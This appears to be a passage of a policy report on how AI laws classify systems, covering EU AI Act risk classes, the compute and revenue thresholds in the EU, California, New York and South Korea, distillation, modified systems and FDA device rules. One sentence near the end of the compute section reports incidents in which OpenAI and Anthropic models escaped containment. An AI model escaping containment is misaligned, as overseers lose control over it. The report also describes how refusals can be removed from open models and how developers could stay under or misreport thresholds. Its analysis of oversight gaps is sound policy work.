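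The fall in unclear cases from 40 to 11 percent may partly reflect a clearer law, but the two samples differ too much to confirm this. Neither was representative of the European market. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which contains the 2023 analysis, acknowledges that most of the systems are industrial, that the sample leans towards Germany, and that some classifications are unclear only because the researchers had too little information. A provider knows its own product better, so it would have fewer such doubts.

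The 2023 analysis also left out the Article 6(3) exemption, which would have moved some systems out of the high-risk class but created new uncertainty about others. Some early information on the exemption's conditions comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions and surveyed their systems. EDPS (2025) found little reported profiling among the systems that might fall under Annex III. If those reports are accurate, the profiling exclusion would leave many of these systems eligible for the exemption.

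The appliedAI researchers had nothing to gain from either classification, so they could leave unclear cases open, but a provider has to choose a risk class before it can sell its system. The high-risk share of the 2023 sample would have been 18 percent if providers had put every unclear system in the lower class, and 58 percent if they had put them all in the higher one.

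## Compute and revenue thresholds for the largest models

Developers of the largest models have less freedom to choose their own classification, because the laws on those models use numerical thresholds. The main measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large language model has no single use that legislators could list, and nobody can test its abilities until it exists. But a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. Several laws therefore treat a large amount of compute as a sign that a model could be dangerous.

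The most common threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much compute at the time. California legislators copied the figure into a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is now law in California, New York and South Korea.

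### The number in each law

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose AI model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or makes images or video from text | Rule of thumb with exceptions both ways |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Presumption that the provider can contest |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
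| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Same revenue test | In force from January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | State-of-the-art technology, and potential for widespread, serious harm | In force since January 2026, with fines postponed |

The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP. A model above the threshold can still fail to count as general-purpose if it does only one thing well. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a large model that can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks.

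The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. The provider must then test the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

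The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

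The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. Three months later she signed a rewritten version that follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the new version replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York has begun registering the companies the law covers, according to the Korean news report *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026).

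These laws use similar numbers in different ways. In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a model below that threshold can also be covered. In California and New York, a model below 10²⁶ FLOP is outside the law however dangerous it is. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that South Korea requires all three of its conditions to be met. A developer that fails any one of them therefore escapes the safety duties.

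### Large developers with little revenue

Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but has sold nothing. In California it is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but needs no safety framework. New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer, because a training run of that size costs well over $100 million. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, may be a similar case. It had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product, though it does not disclose how much compute it uses.

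A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties under California's law, because revenue matters only after a model exceeds the compute threshold.

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and revenue can be read from a company's accounts. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a company also can't escape the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But revenue measures how well a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. The threshold also takes effect with a delay, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million in March 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

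### Six operations per parameter per token

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute that most language models need:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, predicting what comes next takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

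A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 63 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The developer would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 240 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many smaller networks and send each token through only a few of them. The formula counts only the parameters active for each token, since the rest add no computation. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every parameter had been active, the total would have been 6 × 10²⁵,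 well above the EU's threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense example, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 37 of 671 billion active | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025), 32 billion of 1 trillion active | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (2024), 405 billion, dense | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
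| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4 because the model's developer, xAI, has not published one. The other figures are calculated from parameter and token counts that the developers disclosed. The totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 cover only each model's main training run.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the South Korean government believed no model anywhere met its criteria. That is hard to interpret because Grok 4, released six months earlier, had about five times the required compute if Epoch AI's estimate is right. The government may have doubted the estimate, or it may have thought that the model failed one of the other two conditions, which depend much more on judgment.

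### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold covers fewer capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original 2023 GPT-4 on most standard tests, but its training used about a sixth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 therefore falls below the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend had continued for the 38 months from Biden's order in October 2023 to December 2026, the compute needed would have fallen about 27-fold. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the time of the order would now need about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's line for systemic risk. The estimate is uncertain, and the halving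 time could plausibly be as long as 14 months. In that case, the same model would now need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still far below 10²⁶.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to be careful with this kind of extrapolation. It retested many of the improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Most of the rest seems to have come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and the switch happened once, before any of these laws existed. A small developer may therefore gain less from new methods than the average suggests.

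Small models have kept improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. Such a card can hold a compressed model of roughly 40 billion parameters. A dense model of that size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, more than nearly any developer had reported using. So within a year or so, models that almost certainly fell below the threshold could match performance that had recently required one of the largest models.

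### Distillation from a larger model

One reason small models improve so quickly is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student learns from worked solutions instead of having to discover them.

DeepSeek measured the effect in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family in two separate ways. When trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, the model solved 47 percent of the problems in AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples produced mostly by R1, it solved 73 percent. R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters, solved 80 percent.

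Distillation used very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and training made two passes over them, it took 6 × (32 × 10⁹ parameters) × (8 × 10⁹ tokens), or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Renting the chips would cost a few thousand dollars. Distillation would add less than a thousandth to the compute Alibaba had used to train the student model, so it could hardly ever push a model over a compute threshold.

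New York's original law tried to deal with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra, which notes that California's law has no such clause. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the distillation clause has apparently been dropped. The clause would probably have missed the cheapest cases anyway. DeepSeek's student model cost far less than $5 million to distil, and its teacher was well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

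One argument for leaving student models out of the law is that a student is usually weaker than its teacher, so if the law covers the teacher, someone has already tested the more dangerous model. But the teacher's safeguards may not carry over to the student. The teacher's developer can refuse dangerous requests and ban abusive customers, while anyone who downloads the student can remove its refusals and use it in private.

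### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The formula works best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used this method on DeepSeek-V3 and raised its score on the AIME math exam from 16 to 71 percent. The company later reported that this stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the original training. Under a law that counted every operation, the model's compute total would have risen by only about 4 percent, although its score more than quadrupled.

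Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute on this stage as on pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

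As the later stages of training use more compute, it matters more which operations a law counts. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model). California's law counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses it to generate 20 trillion tokens of practice material, then trains it further on the best 5 trillion. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction.

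| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the material | 2 × 70 billion × 20 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best of it | 6 × 70 billion × 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 11.2 × 10²⁴ |

In the EU the total is 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Without the writing stage, the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A developer working at ten times this scale would face the same question in California and could argue that writing data is not part of training. A developer could also buy the data from another company, and Recital 111 does not specify whose compute counts in that case.

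### Computation during use

Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it work longer on each problem or try several times. DeepSeek had its reinforcement-learning model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 71 to 87 percent. This used no additional training compute, but each final answer took 64 times as much compute to produce.

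None of the thresholds counts computation during use, which would be hard to include. The amount varies from one request to the next, and customers often choose it. A developer cannot know before release that someone will spend $10,000 on a single question. Yet two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how well each uses extra computation.

### Drift and deliberate avoidance

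All these changes would have happened without any AI law. Compute is expensive, and a developer that needs less of it can charge lower prices or train a better model for the same money. DeepSeek had another reason to use less compute, because US export controls kept the most powerful chips out of China. So when a capable model falls below a threshold, the usual explanation is drift, meaning that the technology changed while the threshold stayed the same.

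A developer close to the threshold could easily avoid it deliberately. If it planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could train on 20 percent fewer tokens and finish at 9.6 × 10²⁴, with only a slight loss of quality. It could also stop a run early or leave synthetic data out of its compute count. The developer of a model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could not avoid the EU threshold in these ways, because it would have to give up 98 percent of its compute.

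Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a developer trained a model to stay under a threshold. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the proof would be in training plans and internal messages that outsiders never see. If developers were avoiding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though, there should be unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above it, and the pattern should have appeared after legislators settled on the number in December 2023. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are poor candidates because they used only about a third of that compute, and a developer trying to stay just under the threshold would have had no reason to stop so early.

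A developer could also report a false number. In November 2026, several civil-society groups, some members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

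### Why legislators still use compute

Compute has practical advantages over other tests. A developer can calculate it before spending money on training, so it knows early whether it will need a safety team. In its guidelines, the Commission defends the measure as "straightforward for providers to estimate", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its estimate and its method.

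An inspector can also check the compute figure by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their average speed. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3. The formula's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore implies that each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its rated speed in a common number format. That is a normal rate for a large training run, so the two estimates support each other. Inspectors cannot run this kind of check on stated purposes or descriptions of human review, which decide coverage under other laws.

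The thresholds also exempt almost everyone else. At that speed and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs around $17 million and 10²⁶ around $170 million, so few universities or small companies will ever cross either threshold by accident. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but it would mean testing thousands of harmless ones, and the results would come only after training.

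These are good reasons to use compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but weaker reasons to make it the only test. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones it covered. The legislators who passed SB 53 a year later kept the threshold but acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future.

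### Designating models and changing the number

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must also adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the European Commission can consider many factors that compute doesn't measure. It says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which would help cover models that gain most of their ability from reinforcement learning or from working on a problem for a long time. Annex XIII of the Act also lists the model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

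The Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Suppose that the best model of 2026 can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, and that a distilled model with the same ability appears in 2028. By then the most advanced models will be much better, so the distilled model may no longer match them. It can still help an amateur break into the hospital's computers, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

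Biology models are another difficult case. The American company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Because proteins are neither language nor images, ESM3 also does not meet the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. TechNews' *下一個 AI 危機是什麼？* (2026) describes a study that argues for classifying it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk anyway. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 would have crossed it, but none of the laws that use 10²⁶ FLOP today kept that threshold.

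As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or changed the threshold. The scientific panel has existed only since June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members were still deciding what to work on first when they met on 23 November. The Commission has used other powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the Commission sent to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment.

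*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which should eventually let outsiders see which models the Commission has missed. A competitor or researcher who finds a dangerous model missing from the list could then raise it with the panel.

The threshold is hard to revise because there are good arguments for both raising and lowering it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with only a handful when legislators chose that figure. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as developers build larger ones, but one meant to cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage should fall as training becomes more efficient. The Act defines systemic risk by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, which supports raising the threshold. Raising it to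 10²⁶ FLOP would match the American laws, but it would exclude models like Llama 3.1 and leave the most capable small models even further below the threshold.

The South Korean state has no power to designate a model that does not meet the country's legal conditions. In August 2026, ten members of parliament proposed a bill that would let the state designate and supervise models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

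California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer could verify the result. These criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, since few measures of danger would meet all three as well. The department can only advise, so any new definition would need another act of the legislature.

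## Systems that are split, combined or changed after classification

A training-compute total describes a model at the end of training, and a risk class describes a product as first sold. But companies assemble products from separate parts, customers connect them to other software, and providers update them every few weeks. Any of these steps can add a dangerous function without anyone reclassifying the system.

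### A hiring agent in three parts

Suppose a company sells a hiring agent made of three modules. An employer gives it a job description and a folder of résumés, and it returns a ranked list of applicants.

| Module | Task | Status if a company sold it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns résumés into fields for employers, dates and degrees | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Summariser | Lists the passages that bear on each job requirement | Arguably exempt as a preparatory task |
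| Ranker | Counts the requirements with at least one passage and sorts the applicants | Probably not an AI system, because a programmer wrote the rule |

In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It says the aim is to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules "by system design". The company's agent ranks job applicants, so it is high-risk even if each of its three modules is harmless on its own. The parser and summariser lose their Article 6(3) exemption for as long as they are part of the agent. The ranker's simple formula probably makes no difference, because the agent as a whole still infers its output from the résumés.

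The Commission exempts procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. If the company added a module that books interviews after a recruiter has chosen whom to see, that module could stay exempt. The parser does not meet this test here, but it would if a customer bought it to fill in a staff directory.

Testing the modules separately could also miss the agent's worst mistakes. If the parser loses a past job in 20 percent of résumés with a layout common abroad and in 2 percent of the others, applicants who use that layout are ten times as likely to drop down the list because of a lost job. A test of the ranker alone would not reveal this problem, because the ranker makes no counting errors.

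The draft applies the same principle to cooperating AI agents if their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The word "intended" means that the principle does not clearly cover high-risk uses that nobody planned. For example, a company might give a general-purpose agent access to its email and files and ask it to "deal with the vacancy in accounts". The agent could rank the applicants without being told to, even though its provider had forbidden hiring uses and nobody at the company had chosen to use it for hiring.

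*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Act's rule on changes of purpose does not suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. It also describes a milder case, in which HR staff use a general assistant to summarise résumés and gradually start using it to compare candidates. If that made their employer the provider of a high-risk system, many employers would become providers without noticing, but if it did not, the comparisons would get no scrutiny.

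When the modules come from different companies, the provider of the finished agent is responsible for all of them. Article 25(4) requires the provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider that uses an open-source parser must therefore find the problem with foreign layouts itself.

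### Medical products with several functions

US law on medical software considers each function of a product separately. If a product has both a device function and a software function that is not a device, the FDA must not regulate the non-device function as a device, but it may assess how that function affects the device function when reviewing the latter. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose, so a program that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The agency applies the same approach to hardware, and to device functions that it does not review because their risk is low.

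The FDA would review the irregular-heartbeat detector in an app that also keeps a diary of meals and exercise and gives diet tips. If the detector used the diary to ignore a fast pulse during exercise, the agency could also examine what happens when the diary is wrong. It would not examine whether the diet tips were any good.

For the hiring agent, the FDA's method would often give the same result as the European one, because a reviewer of the ranking function could ask how the parser's errors affected the ranking. The methods differ when every part is exempt. The FDA's policy on mixed products applies only if at least one function is a device, while the European Commission can classify a combination as high-risk even if none of its parts would be. The FDA might still regulate such a product by treating its combined purpose as a separate function.

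Companies benefit under the American method from keeping functions separate. According to RAPS, the FDA says that separation can help control risks, especially in cybersecurity. In an introduction to its transcript of the FDA guidance, the consultancy Innolitics recommends a clean split because it can reduce a developer's regulatory work. Both reasons can apply to the same product, since a barrier that stops a fault from spreading also reduces what a reviewer needs to see. If the functions were separated only on paper and data still flowed between them, the developer would have less regulatory work but the risk would not fall.

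### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr notes that under the Commission's general handbook on product rules, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

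He illustrates the difficulties with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. His cases lead to roughly these results:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also evaluates employees for promotion, adds attendance records and analyses video | Very likely |
| The retailer ranks applicants for all its jobs | Unclear, because the purpose grows but stays within the same listed use |
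| The retailer retrains the system on the latest year of applications | Probably not, if the assessment planned for it and performance stays within the limits |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights in the vendor's settings menu | Depends on whether the assessment covered those settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one | Depends on what the assessment anticipated and how much the results change |

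The initial assessment decides most of these cases, and Schnurr observes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write it. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so they also write the list of planned changes and later judge whether an update is on it. An authority can object that the list was too vague, but only after the update is in use.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a provider's plan lets each retraining lower the ranker's disparate-impact ratio, a measure of fairness between groups, by up to 0.02 from the previous version. The ratio starts at 0.88 and falls by 0.01 every quarter. After nine quarters it is 0.79, below the usual warning level of 0.8, although every update stayed within the plan. If the plan had measured each version against the first, the decline would have exceeded the limit.

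Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. He otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, because providers who fear a new assessment may stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrow rule, gave support or input to the series that includes his paper, but the concern is reasonable. A provider that discovers a bias against older applicants should not have to weigh the benefit of fixing it against the cost of a new assessment.

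An update to one product can also change how another behaves. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system rates each patient's risk before surgery. A second, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff sooner about those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, as its plan allows. If the system used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150, staff get the earlier alerts for 50 fewer patients. The new ratings may well be more accurate, but nobody has tested the alerts with them, and neither product has changed enough to need a new assessment.

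### Who becomes responsible for a changed system

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. When the retailer adds promotions and video analysis, it takes over the provider's duties for its version, and the original vendor is no longer the provider of that version.

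This could leave the duties with a company that has never seen the training data. The European Parliament and Council therefore used the Digital Omnibus to spell out what the original provider must share, including adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also made failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. The Act doesn't seem to require customers to tell the original provider about a modification, so a provider with thousands of customers may never find out. The European Commission said in May that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

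Under the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the company can use a third of the Act's general compute thresholds instead, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

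The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so someone who modifies it becomes a provider at a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each to make it answer dangerous requests would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶), or 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of that threshold. Researchers have removed the refusals from open models with far fewer examples.

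The threshold for becoming a provider also rises with the compute used to train the original model. If a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, another company could use a further 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, although that is 16 times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model.

The Commission set a high compute threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties, and most fine-tuning is harmless. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own product manuals should not have to file documents. But the rule is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is a poor guide to that. The rule for AI systems partly makes up for this, since anyone who sells a modified model as a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system however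 little compute they used. That rule does not help with a model that someone has modified to assist with cyberattacks and released for general use.

The compute rule applies only to companies other than a model's original provider. According to Orrick, the guidelines count anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Commission never clearly defined "model", which leaves the status of certain modified models uncertain.

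### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

In the US, the maker of a cleared device must normally seek a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change is that important and keeps its reasons on file. This worked reasonably well for hardware, but a developer that retrains its model every month could need a new review each time, or could persuade itself that it never needs one.

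In December 2022, Congress created an alternative that lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

Suppose the FDA clears an app that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. The app's plan allows retraining on new images if each version finds at least 90 percent of the melanomas in a fixed test set, on both light and dark skin.

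- A new version finds 92 percent on both, so the maker can release it the same day.
- The next finds 95 percent on light skin and 86 percent on dark skin. It fails the test, and the maker cannot release it under the plan.
- A third version also diagnoses eczema. The plan does not cover that, and because it is a new use, the maker needs a new review.

The AI Act's exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale and can reject limits that are too loose. In the EU, a notified body could do this for a medical device, but nobody outside the company does it for a résumé ranker. The FDA also has a rule against gradual drift. A competitor that wants to show its product is similar to a device with such a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker changed later.

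### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after that date, although the bans in Article 5 apply regardless. Of these older systems, only those meant for public authorities must comply by a set deadline, in 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply. The new wording refers to the application date of "Chapter III", parts of which start at different times, but the preamble makes clear that the relevant date is the one for the provisions concerned. The cut-off is therefore 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The change gives providers extra time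 to prepare, and also 16 or 24 more months in which to launch systems that may never have to comply.

Under the preamble, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the cut-off can keep selling others indefinitely, with no additional duties, as long as the design stays the same. A company that signs up its first customer for a résumé ranker on 1 December 2027 could sell the same ranker to 5,000 employers in 2031. A competitor that launches an identical product on 3 December 2027 would need a conformity assessment for its first sale.

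Laws often protect existing products in this way. Without the rule, employers might have to switch off software they had bought in good faith, and many small providers would need assessments in the same month. Old software also tends to fall out of use on its own. For example, a provider whose ranker runs on another company's language model may have to replace the model when that company retires it, and the replacement could count as a significant change.

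It is unclear what else would count as a significant change. The Act's preamble equates the term with a substantial modification, meaning one that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee. But an exempt system has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to check an update against. A provider could describe each update as routine, and an authority would have to reconstruct what the system was like in 2027 to prove otherwise.

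The rule gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave their systems alone, even if they know how to make them fairer. There is no documented case of a provider doing either, and providers have had little occasion to freeze their systems because the first cut-off is still a year away. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) found little documentation of companies sidestepping any part of the Act, partly because it was so new. Early launches would show up as an unusual number of new products in the autumn of 2027, but exempt systems don't have to register, so nobody will have a full list.

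A milder version of the same rule applies to general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Later training by the original provider does not create a new model, so a company that kept improving an old model could apparently still use the later deadline.

### Old medical devices and their descendants

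The EU's transition for older medical devices is stricter than Article 111(2), because it ends at the end of 2028. Until then, makers must monitor their devices and report incidents under the new regulation's rules, so authorities can learn about a dangerous old app even though nobody has reassessed it.

A significant change to a device ends its transition period early. Medical device authorities have published guidance on which changes are significant, with a flowchart and examples for software. A new diagnostic feature counts as significant, but a security patch does not. Schnurr recommends the guidance as a model for the AI Act.

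For fifty years, the United States has regulated new medical devices partly by comparing them with older ones. When Congress began to require premarket review in 1976, it let most devices already on sale stay on the market. It also created the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, which lets a new device enter the market if it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. Once cleared, the device can serve as a predicate for the next one.

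Nearly all medical AI in the US has come through this route. Of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, 1,553 have a 510(k) number, according to IntuitionLabs. Another 40 entered as new types of device without a predicate, and 21 went through the full approval process for the highest class.

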